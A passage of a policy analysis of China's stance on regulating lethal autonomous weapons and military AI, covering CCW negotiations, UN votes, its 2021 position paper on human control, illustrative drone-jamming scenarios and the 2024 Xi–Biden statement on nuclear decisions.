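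In its 2016 case for new law, China argued that "the development and use" of LAWS would lower the threshold and cost of war and make wars more frequent. Part of that danger comes from owning the weapons, because a government that can fight without risking its soldiers may be readier to start a war, even if it has never used such weapons before. A ban on use alone would reduce this danger only if the government expected to obey it once fighting began.

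The best argument for banning only the use of these weapons is that a wider ban would be very hard to check. Inspectors can look for a nerve gas plant, but a lawful drone and a forbidden one may differ only in a software setting. A ban on development would also affect laboratories and companies that do civilian work on the same navigation and image recognition, which China has consistently been protective of. Use is easier to check because it leaves wreckage, witnesses and sometimes data logs, although investigators cannot tell from a crater whether an operator approved the strike.

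This argument has more force against a ban on development than against one on production or sale. States would not need to send inspectors into software companies to agree, for example, not to export a weapon that nobody can stop. China may have moved in this direction in 2022, when it proposed an instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems", a phrase that could cover making them as well as using them. Other delegations would be right to ask whether the 2018 limit still applies.

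### A treaty once conditions have matured

China's statement of April 2018 did not lead to negotiations. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the different positions states took. Some wanted a binding instrument, others a political declaration, and others more work on applying existing law, for example through weapons reviews. Another view was that existing law needed no additions. The group did not choose between these options. China accepted the report by consensus, along with a principle that suited it well, that nothing agreed in the CCW should "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology.

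By 2026 China had made its support for a binding instrument conditional, saying it favoured one "once conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. She called the position "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

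The phrase does not specify when conditions are mature, but China's papers suggest that the test is agreement on a definition, since they put that before everything else. The GGE reached that agreement in September 2026. Eight weeks later, China abstained on the call for negotiations, so the lack of a definition was probably not what had kept it from supporting them.

A Chinese diplomat could reasonably answer that the scope of a ban was still open, because the group had agreed on which weapons to discuss but had not accepted China's division between unacceptable and acceptable ones. But states would normally settle that question in negotiations. The answer also means that the condition has changed from agreeing on a definition of LAWS to agreeing on which LAWS to ban, and that agreement would make up most of the treaty.

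### China's votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in October or November, and the full assembly votes again some weeks later. The totals differ slightly because some delegations that miss the first vote attend the second. In 2024, for example, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added five votes in favour at the second stage, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

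The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 text called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 text called for those negotiations. Separate resolutions cover military AI in general and, since 2025, AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

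| Resolution | Result | China |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152–4–11 (full assembly) | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 (full assembly) | Not among the three against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 (committee); 164–6–7 (full assembly) | Not shown by the totals |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 (committee) | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159–2–5 (full assembly) | Not among the two against |
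| Military AI, 2025 | Five against | Not among the five against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 (committee) | Not among the eight against |

The table's clearest entry is its latest, for 29 October 2026, when China was one of nine states, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, that abstained on the call for negotiations. Where the table shows only that China did not vote against, China may have voted in favour, abstained or missed the vote, so its position may have changed between its two known abstentions.

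The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) names China and Russia among the resolution's additional sponsors, but this is probably a cataloguing mistake. The note naming them refers to a different meeting from the one that adopted the resolution, and it would be odd for Russia to sponsor a text on a process that it has resisted for years. The entry should not count as evidence that China voted yes in 2025.

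The reports on these resolutions include no explanation of vote by China, so its reasons for abstaining in 2026 can only be inferred. The most likely reason is the condition about maturity. Abstaining was also diplomatically useful because it kept China out of a very small group of opponents without committing it to the majority's timetable. Three weeks before the vote, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo called at the UN for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

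Meanwhile, some governments that had been less supportive of a treaty than China in 2018 had overtaken it. Belgium, which campaigners listed as an opponent in 2018, was one of seven countries that proposed opening negotiations in November 2026. France, which had rejected new law outright, joined 49 other states on 22 October in calling it urgent to establish human control over the use of force. China's formal support for a treaty had changed much less.

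Votes on military AI in general have been easier for China, largely because of the United States, which supported the 2024 resolution but voted against the 2025 one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The resolution mainly set up a 2026 meeting for states to exchange views and consider next steps, so China gave up very little by supporting or tolerating it.

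Mexico's nuclear resolution divided states more sharply. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. China was therefore the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not vote against the resolution.

### Declarations outside the United Nations

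Governments have also negotiated several non-treaty texts on military AI outside the UN. China accepted the first but none of the later ones.

In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. It ended with a short call to action on using military AI responsibly, which China and roughly 60 states in all endorsed. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". About as many states endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the final document. China and the United States did not sign it.

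The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the first summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration is voluntary and calls for legal reviews, trained operators, testing and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. China has called for much the same in its own papers, so the content is probably not the main reason China has not endorsed it.

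China's statements suggest that an agreement's sponsor and setting matter more. Shen Jian, then China's disarmament ambassador, told students at the University of Geneva in April 2026 that rules for military AI should keep the UN in the leading role and rest on thorough consultation and consensus. People's Daily Online's *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026) reported the lecture, which also covered the GGE. An American declaration that other states can only sign would not meet Shen's standard, and the REAIM texts would also fare badly against it. But China signed the first REAIM text, in The Hague, so the principle cannot be absolute. That text was also the vaguest of the three, so China may have found it easier to accept.

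### The September text and the Review Conference

The GGE finished its work on Friday 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to the review conference's preparatory committee. By September 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, was running the sessions around a "rolling text", a draft divided into boxes for the different elements of an instrument, which he revised as delegations debated it. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a week in which in den Bosch rewrote the first box by Thursday and delegations spent Friday on new wording from the Red Cross about a weapon's critical functions.

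The result was a set of elements for an instrument, including the definition. Campaigners thought these were a good enough basis for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) pointed out that the group did not decide the instrument's legal status. A state could accept every element and still maintain that they belonged in a voluntary code. The text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

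News reports on the September session do not quote China, which did not block the report.

Positions were far apart before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In early September, Brazil had called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did the same on behalf of the African countries. In early October, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The Red Cross and the campaigners wanted to give negotiators one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

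Russia halted the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, in the debate. Without Russia's consent, the conference could not adopt an agenda. The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* that the conference's Swiss president was still trying to resolve the dispute six hours later. Russia's representative promised the president "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

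The parties agreed on the GGE's new two-year mandate in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They undertook to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, a weaker verb than "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The procedural dispute also prevented the parties from reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules, which is one purpose of a review conference.

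News reports on the week blame Russia and the United States for the weak result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including these two, and Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) adds Israel. In the Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists accuse "military powers like Russia and the United States" of blocking stronger language. None of these reports names China as an obstacle or quotes anything it said at the conference.

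This silence may mean that China supported stronger terms in the closed sessions, stayed out of the argument, or raised objections that Russia and the United States were already making more loudly. In any case, the outcome closely fits China's position, because work on an instrument continues inside the CCW by consensus and no state has to decide before 2028 whether conditions have matured.

### Why China prefers the CCW

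An unflattering explanation for China's attachment to the CCW is that the forum's consensus rule lets China take credit for supporting a ban while the United States or Russia blocks it. If both gave way, China could still block the treaty itself. A more charitable explanation is that China sincerely wants a treaty but sees no point in one that would restrict its own forces but not those of the United States.

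The history of landmines supports the second explanation. When CCW talks in the mid-1990s produced only modest limits on mines, a group of willing states negotiated a complete ban in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw because they faced a threat from Russia, which had kept its mines. Campaigners are now considering a similar route for autonomous weapons through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. China would probably stay outside such a treaty under either explanation, so we could not infer much about its motives from its absence.

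The October vote is more informative. The worry about an empty treaty is a good reason not to join one without the United States, but a poor reason to abstain on a call for negotiations. A vote in favour would have bound China to nothing, and it could have gone on insisting that the talks stay in the CCW, where the United States and Russia are both members. Negotiators can also protect a state from being bound alone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for instance, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. China could propose a similar clause for autonomous weapons, listing the main military powers. (The clause works almost too well, since several of the 44, including China, have still not ratified and the test ban is still not in force.)

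The first explanation therefore accounts for China's recent conduct better, but it does not justify claiming that China has been secretly wrecking the talks. China let the GGE adopt a definition much wider than its own, and the public record of the 2026 conference contains no Chinese veto. According to the record, China benefits from other countries' objections and has shown no urgency about getting them withdrawn.

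The GGE's new mandate will make this position harder to maintain. By 2028 the group has to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, so China, as a member, will have to take a side or block the recommendation. If China supports a protocol while the United States and Russia still refuse, the unflattering explanation will look much weaker. If it says conditions have not yet matured, other delegations can fairly ask which conditions it means.

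## What China's 2021 paper means by human control of weapons

Any instrument the GGE recommends in 2028 will have to specify what people must be able to do with the autonomous weapons that stay legal. China gave its most detailed answer in a position paper on regulating military uses of AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the paper on 13 December 2021, at the opening of the CCW's previous review conference. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind in the CCW.

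China's paper is less than a thousand words long in English. It deals with military AI as a whole and mentions neither LAWS nor nuclear weapons, although it mentions strategic stability more than once. China arranged its demands under eight headings, and most of what a commander or an engineer could act on is under three of them: technological security, research and development, and risk management.

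### The eight headings

On strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It does not specify how large an advantage must be to count as absolute, so a staff officer could not turn this request into an order. The request is presumably aimed at the United States. In October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority", according to China Daily.

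On military policy, China says in the paper that countries may develop advanced weapons and improve their "legitimate defense capabilities" but must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. This limits a government's purposes rather than its weapons, so the same drone, running the same software, could be acceptable for defence and unacceptable for conquest. China also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, but it would not see this as applying to Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory.

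The demands on law and ethics mostly restate existing duties, such as making sure that new weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. China adds that countries should follow "national or regional ethical norms", which lets each apply its own. It also asks them to prevent indiscriminate effects caused by misusing a weapon. This doesn't cover cases where soldiers use a weapon as intended and it still misidentifies a farmer as a soldier.

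The paper's two most important demands come under technological security. It says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". To meet the first demand, a commander would at least have to put each weapon in the charge of someone who can influence what it does. But China does not define control, so the commander cannot tell how much influence is enough. It is also unclear which systems are "relevant".

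Suspension is more concrete, because an engineer would have to give the weapon a way to receive a stop order and something safe to do when it arrives, such as climbing away or disarming the warhead. She would also have to protect the order from forgery, since an enemy who could fake it could switch off the whole fleet. The English wording is weaker on suspension than on control. Weapons "must" be under human control, but governments only have to make efforts on suspension, so a government could claim it had complied even if its weapon could not be stopped.

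The same heading includes two demands about data. One is to keep AI data secure, which is a real engineering task because someone who tampers with the training images can make a weapon misidentify a bus as a troop carrier. The other, that "the military use of AI data should be restricted", is hard to understand. Every military AI system, including China's, needs data, and China does not specify which data or which uses it means.

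Under research and development, China asks for "necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons". This cycle runs from the first specification through design, testing and combat to the last software update. A team that took the demand seriously would involve operators while it was still sketching the screens, test whether tired operators noticed the machine's mistakes, and repeat the tests after each update. But China leaves each country to judge what is "necessary", so a less serious team could hold only one meeting with operators at each stage.

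China also wants countries to regard humans as "the final subject of responsibility" and to set up a way to hold them accountable. In practice, an armed force would need logs of what the weapon detected and what its operator saw, and a named officer who answers for each mission. This usefully rules out blaming the machine. But several people could be responsible for a bad strike, including the programmer, the officer who approved the weapon for service, the commander who launched it and the operator at the screen. China does not explain how to choose between them. Holding someone responsible without giving them control can also be unfair, because the operator may be blamed for an attack she had no real chance of stopping.

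The demand for training covers only operators. A commander who sends a weapon into a town has at least as much need as its operator to know how it will behave there. China partly filled this gap in its 2022 paper by adding developers, but it still left out commanders.

Under risk management, China recommends "tiered and categorized regulation", which means sorting uses of AI by type and danger and applying stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. For example, software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes might need no special approval, while software that picks targets might need a minister's approval. China does not name any tiers. It also asks countries to avoid "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. To apply this, officials who buy weapons would need a threshold, such as a maximum rate of false identifications in fog or under jamming. The paper sets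 none, and without one, countries tend to stop considering a technology premature once a war starts.

In the sections on rule-making and international cooperation, China calls for a "universal international regime" and norms based on broad consensus. It does not mention a binding treaty here, though it did in 2016. It asks rich countries to help poorer ones govern AI, and it objects to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which would include American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. This objection is in tension with its request earlier in the paper that countries reduce the risk of military AI spreading, because the same chips can train medical models and targeting models, and restricting them hinders both uses.

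The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the whole document "gibberish", chiefly because China did not propose to restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The complaint about restrictions is fair, but "gibberish" is too harsh, because an army that built a stop command into every weapon, kept proper logs and retested after every software change would be safer than one that did none of this. The article also wrongly claimed that neither China nor the United States had any rules on such weapons, although the Pentagon had had some since 2012.

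A more serious weakness is that nobody could check whether a country was complying, because China proposes no inspections, reports or exchange of test results. China supports verification for some other weapons. In its November 2025 white paper, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English, it calls for a binding protocol on biological weapons with "an effective verification mechanism" and notes that it had received 701 inspections under the chemical weapons treaty by the end of 2024. The passages on military AI contain nothing similar. Even if software is hard to inspect, governments could at least show each other how they train operators and what their weapons do when they lose contact.

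### Twelve seconds and a jammed link

Suppose an attack drone flies at 50 metres per second and begins its final approach 600 metres from its target, so that the approach lasts 12 seconds. Video takes 1 second to reach the operator. She needs 5 seconds to see that something is wrong and decide to stop the attack, her command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone needs 2 seconds to pull away. (All these numbers are made up for the example.)

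With a working link, stopping the drone takes 9 seconds. If children run out beside the target, the operator can save them only if they appear in the first 3 seconds of the approach. Even an operator who reacted instantly could not stop the drone in its last 3 seconds, when it is within 150 metres. Suspension "at any time" is therefore literally impossible, as it is for a rifle bullet. China presumably means until the last moment at which stopping is physically possible. Engineers can make that moment later, for example with a warhead that the operator can disarm in flight, but the paper doesn't specify how late it must be.

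If an enemy jams the link 2 seconds into the approach and keeps it jammed, the operator can press stop, but it will have no effect. The drone's next action depends on a choice its engineers made long before.

They could have built it to carry on, in which case nobody could suspend the attack. They could instead have made it wait for a "continue" signal every half second and break off after missing two. It would then detect the jamming after 1 second, pull away over the next 2 seconds and hit nothing. This is consistent with the aim of suspension, but it also lets the enemy abort every attack with a jammer, which few armies would accept. Around the time China submitted its paper, an article on the PLA's China Military Online site recommended that drones be able to act independently if they lose contact with other forces, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter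 from the American research organisation CNA. A compromise would let the drone continue only against a target that its operator had approved before the link failed.

China did not choose between these designs in 2021. It came closest when it asked that human-machine interaction take "the combat environment" into account. An engineer could read this as an instruction to plan for jamming, or as permission to reduce interaction where jamming makes it difficult.

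The example also shows why a stop command is not enough. An operator might identify an artillery piece and approve a drone attack on it, and then lose the link to the drone. In another attack on the same gun, the link might work, but the drone finds the gun by itself and the operator can only call it off. If the only test is whether a person can suspend the attack, the first attack fails and the second passes, even though only in the first has a person judged the target to be lawful.

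The stop command is even less useful when several drones attack together. If eight drones begin their approach at the same moment, the operator finishes checking the first after 6 seconds, in time to stop it. She finishes checking the second after 11 seconds, and her order arrives on impact. Every drone has a working stop command, but seven of the eight attacks go ahead because she can't check them in time to stop them.

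If nobody approved the target, a stop command amounts to control only when the person who can give it knows what the weapon is about to hit and has time to stop it. Otherwise, the command mainly protects against obvious malfunctions, such as a drone turning back towards its own side. China was right to ask for that protection, but a government could provide it and still let the machine choose every target.

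### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The American rule uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the GGE in 2018 that this does not require manual control of the weapon, but means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

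A commander can therefore exercise judgment before launch and have no control afterwards. The jammed drone with an approved target could comply with the directive. So could a drone that picks its own targets, if a commander chose the area, time and type of target with enough care and senior officials had reviewed the design. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or to break off or request more input from its operator. China instead wants a person to be able to stop the weapon. The American rule is more useful under jamming because it doesn't depend on a message getting through. But it doesn't help if the weapon stays within its limits and misidentifies a target, which a person watching might notice.

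"Appropriate" is about as vague as "control". The United States defends the term as flexible, arguing that a missile interceptor and a drone over a city call for different kinds of judgment. That is true, but the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The main difference from the Chinese paper is that the directive binds the American armed forces and makes named officials oversee development, testing and fielding, while China addressed its paper to other governments. Outsiders still can't see much of the result because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

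The American wording may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask what would protect American troops and allies if the revision cut testing short or reduced the human judgment that commanders and operators can exercise. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the January 2023 text by early October.

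"Meaningful human control", the phrase that many states and campaigners prefer, is a stricter standard than either text sets. The operator facing eight drones does not meet it because she has a button but neither the information nor the time to use it well. A commander who launches a self-targeting drone over an area he knows little about would probably not meet it either, even if his superiors called his judgment appropriate. The jammed drone is harder to judge. If the operator approved a particular gun as the target, her approval is still meaningful when the drone reaches it seconds later, but if the drone circles for an hour first, a family may have moved in beside the gun, and her approval no longer covers what is there.

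The Red Cross now uses both "judgment" and "control". Its vice-president, Jürg Lauber, spoke of the need to preserve "human judgment and control over the use of force" at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, in September 2026, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*. Using both terms is sensible, because an operator needs control to correct a mistake while a weapon is in flight, and judgment to do more than approve whatever the system proposes.

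### When a person formally decides

All these phrases are hardest to apply in a case that involves no autonomous weapon. A decision-support system analyses intercepted calls, drone video and satellite pictures and recommends targets, and a human then decides. Suppose the software proposes 300 targets overnight and one officer spends 20 seconds reviewing each one (these numbers are also invented). He finishes in 100 minutes and approves nearly all of them. Gun crews then fire ordinary shells at the coordinates.

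This arrangement meets every demand China made about weapons in 2021. People control the guns and can cease fire at any time, the crews are trained, and a named officer is responsible. But if the software has misidentified an ambulance depot as a supply depot, he probably can't discover the error in 20 seconds. He formally makes the decision, but only among the 300 places the software selected and with the information it provided about each.

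China's paper could partly cover such software, because its title refers to military applications of AI and its demands for accountability and tiered regulation are not limited to weapons. But its demands for human control and suspension apply to "relevant weapon systems", and a program that prints a list isn't obviously a weapon system. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs a chain of attack as a weapon system in its own right. If China accepted that view, its demand for human control would cover the software without any change to the paper's wording.

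Chinese officials have raised concerns about AI's influence on decisions about war, at least when the US military uses it. In March 2026, asked about the US military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". Meng Xiangqing made a similar point at the Shangri-La Dialogue in May, saying that large models were playing a growing role in decisions about war, according to Global Times. But "excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable, and neither man said how much. The PLA is considering the same tools for itself. In late 2021, an article in its newspaper called for officers to train with AI-aided command systems and left "final decision-making" to humans, CNA reported.

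Chinese officials have since used the word "final" often. According to an account based on a report by China's state broadcaster, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2026 that humans must always hold the final power of decision. The officer with the 300 targets already has that power, so a rule meant to help him would have to apply before he decides, to the evidence he sees and the time he has. It might require the software to show the basis for each target and how uncertain it is, a second person to review any target near civilians, and commanders to investigate when reviewers almost never reject a target.

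There are decent reasons not to regulate all such software as a weapon. Armies also use it to plan convoys and forecast the weather, and good software could save lives by spotting a school that is missing from an old map. These reasons support tiered regulation, which China already recommends, and software that recommends targets would belong near the top. *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, a UN News report reposted by kolaking, includes a warning from Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. He says AI is "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war and lets forces strike an unprecedented number of targets each day. If he is right about the numbers, people will have less and less time to consider each target, even though a human still formally makes every decision.

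Clearer rules about which decisions people must make might also help. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that without them, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

### What China kept and dropped after 2021

China has repeated the demand for human control many times since 2021, but has left out most of the detail. The table compares the 2021 paper with three later statements: the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which China submitted to the UN in April 2025; the military AI passages of the November 2025 white paper; and Sun's speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 8 October 2026. The last column relies on press accounts, so an empty entry there may only mean that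 reporters left something out.

| Demand | 2021 paper | April 2025 submission | November 2025 white paper | October 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons under human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Yes |
| Suspension at any time | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| Human-machine interaction across the life cycle | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| Humans finally responsible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
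| Training | Operators | Personnel in general | Ethics and security education | Not reported |
| Tiered regulation | Yes | Yes, with testing by level of risk | No | "Differentiated regulation" |
| No premature use of risky technology | Yes | No | No | Not reported |

The most useful addition is China's April 2025 proposal for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, which begins to explain what tiered regulation would involve. China also introduced a "people-centered approach" to military AI, with respect for human dignity and human rights. In the Chinese text, China asks countries to ensure that people control the relevant weapons, which is slightly more active than the English wording, "under human control". The Chinese text doesn't specify which people should control the weapons or how.

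In the white paper, China added that the purpose of keeping weapons under human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". That would cover a drone that attacks without orders and might cover one that an enemy had hacked, but it would not cover a drone that attacks a crowded market because an officer approved the wrong coordinates. The phrase therefore fits an army's concern for its chain of command better than it fits the protection of civilians, although the next sentence of the white paper requires compliance with the law of armed conflict.

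The white paper also says that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in the outcome of a war. Mao Zedong wrote much the same in 1938, when his forces were poorly armed. The statement is as much a belief about how wars are won as a rule for designing machines. China also promises not to join an AI arms race, and in the same sentence states its intention to keep developing military AI according to its own needs.

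The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points out that the earlier white papers on arms control, from 1995 and 2005, had no chapter on emerging fields such as AI. The subject has therefore become more prominent in Chinese policy, while the instructions have become less detailed. China wrote the suspension demand for the CCW, yet its November 2025 paper to that forum cited the 2021 paper by title and did not mention human control.

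Chinese officials have since moved the requirement "at any time" from suspending a weapon to controlling it. Wu Qian, then the defence ministry's spokesman, said in November 2023 that weapons should always be under human control. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen told a UN meeting in June 2026 that they should remain so "at all times". Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2021 demand and would forbid the jammed drone unless the operator's earlier approval counts as control. Because nobody has defined control, a government can always argue that it does.

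Official translations make the wording even less clear. In a March 2026 statement in Chinese, Jiang called for military AI to be led by people. The English version translated this as "human primacy" and added that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The addition matches what China says elsewhere, so it is probably not an attempt to mislead foreigners. But leading is different from controlling, since a general can lead a battle without controlling each weapon in it.

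Sun's speech in October 2026 included both ideas. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, he called for military AI that is "peaceful and just, reliable and controllable", and for people to lead it, bear final responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under their control. His adjectives are close to the 2021 paper's "security, reliability and manageability". But a weapon is controllable if people can control it, whether or not they do. On a day without jamming, all eight drones in the example are controllable, yet seven of them hit targets that nobody has had time to check.

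China may have stopped mentioning suspension because short speeches leave out details, or because its diplomats think that human control includes it. It may also have noticed that the promise would be hard to keep for any drone that has to fly through jamming. The published statements do not show which explanation is correct. China repeated the demand for suspension in 2022 and has never withdrawn it, so other delegations can still ask for it to be included in the instrument that the GGE is now drafting.

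## Human control of nuclear use: the 2024 Xi–Biden statement and what followed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made this statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement is more specific than China's position on drones and other conventional weapons, which calls for human control without specifying which decisions people must make. However, it does not cover most of what happens before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 a US cabinet member described a wider understanding with Xi, about military action in general, but the Chinese account of the same meeting does not mention one.

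### The pledge China had not made

Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a working paper for the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They undertook to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", which they described as long-standing policy. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, the other two nuclear powers that the treaty recognises.

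Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Xi and Biden had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their officials would discuss the technology's risks. By Asia Financial's account, the talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

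Talks on nuclear arms had gone worse. Chinese and US officials briefly resumed them in November 2023, but the talks stalled, and in July 2024 China suspended them in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes "months of reported resistance" before the Lima meeting and calls the outcome a big victory for Biden. Xi's reasons for agreeing then can only be guessed at. One possibility is that Biden, with nine weeks left in office, could not follow up with further demands, so China could agree to the statement without returning to the nuclear talks it had broken off. China may also have wanted to start on reasonable terms with the next administration.

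### The Lima readouts side by side

The two presidents issued no joint statement, so the agreement is recorded only in their governments' separate readouts. The White House published the American one as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints it beside the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version. Xinhua published the Chinese original in a report by Han and Yang, its reporters at the meeting.

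| Subject | White House | Foreign Ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Xi and Biden affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same wording, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("should maintain human control of the decision on using nuclear weapons") |
| Cooperation on AI, and AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
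| Risks of AI systems and AI safety | Yes | No | No |
| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No | No |

The American and Chinese readouts in English are almost identical on nuclear use, which is unusual for rival readouts and suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. According to the American readout, both leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible" manner. The Chinese readout has no such passage, although China used similar wording in its 2021 position paper.

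China is therefore very unlikely to have objected to the content. It may have preferred not to present military AI as a matter to settle with the United States, since its diplomats want the UN to lead on the subject, or someone in Beijing may simply have shortened the text. Either way, other governments can quote the nuclear sentence to China as its own account of what Xi agreed to, but they have to rely on the White House's account or the 2021 paper for military AI in general.

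The grammar of the Chinese original also allows a broader reading, in which the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the *use* of nuclear weapons. Use includes firing a weapon as well as deciding to fire it. The ministry's translators chose the narrower meaning, human control of the decision, which matches the American text, so there is little reason to argue for the broader one. The Chinese verb 应 means "should", which is softer than "must".

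The most important word in the statement is "maintain", which implies that people already control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents therefore promised to keep an existing arrangement, and neither had to dismantle a system, cancel a programme or rewrite an order.

### The decision and the steps around it

Using nuclear weapons takes several steps, and the Lima sentence mentions only one. The table gives the author's reading of what AI could do at each step without violating the sentence as written. Neither readout goes into this much detail.

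| Step | What happens | What AI could do under the Lima wording |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars register a possible missile launch | Pick out a rocket's heat from sunlight on clouds |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real and how large it is | Make that judgement and pass it upwards |
| Recommendation | Staff give the leader options | Rank the options and draft the strike plan |
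| Decision | The leader orders nuclear use or declines to | Advise, but not decide |
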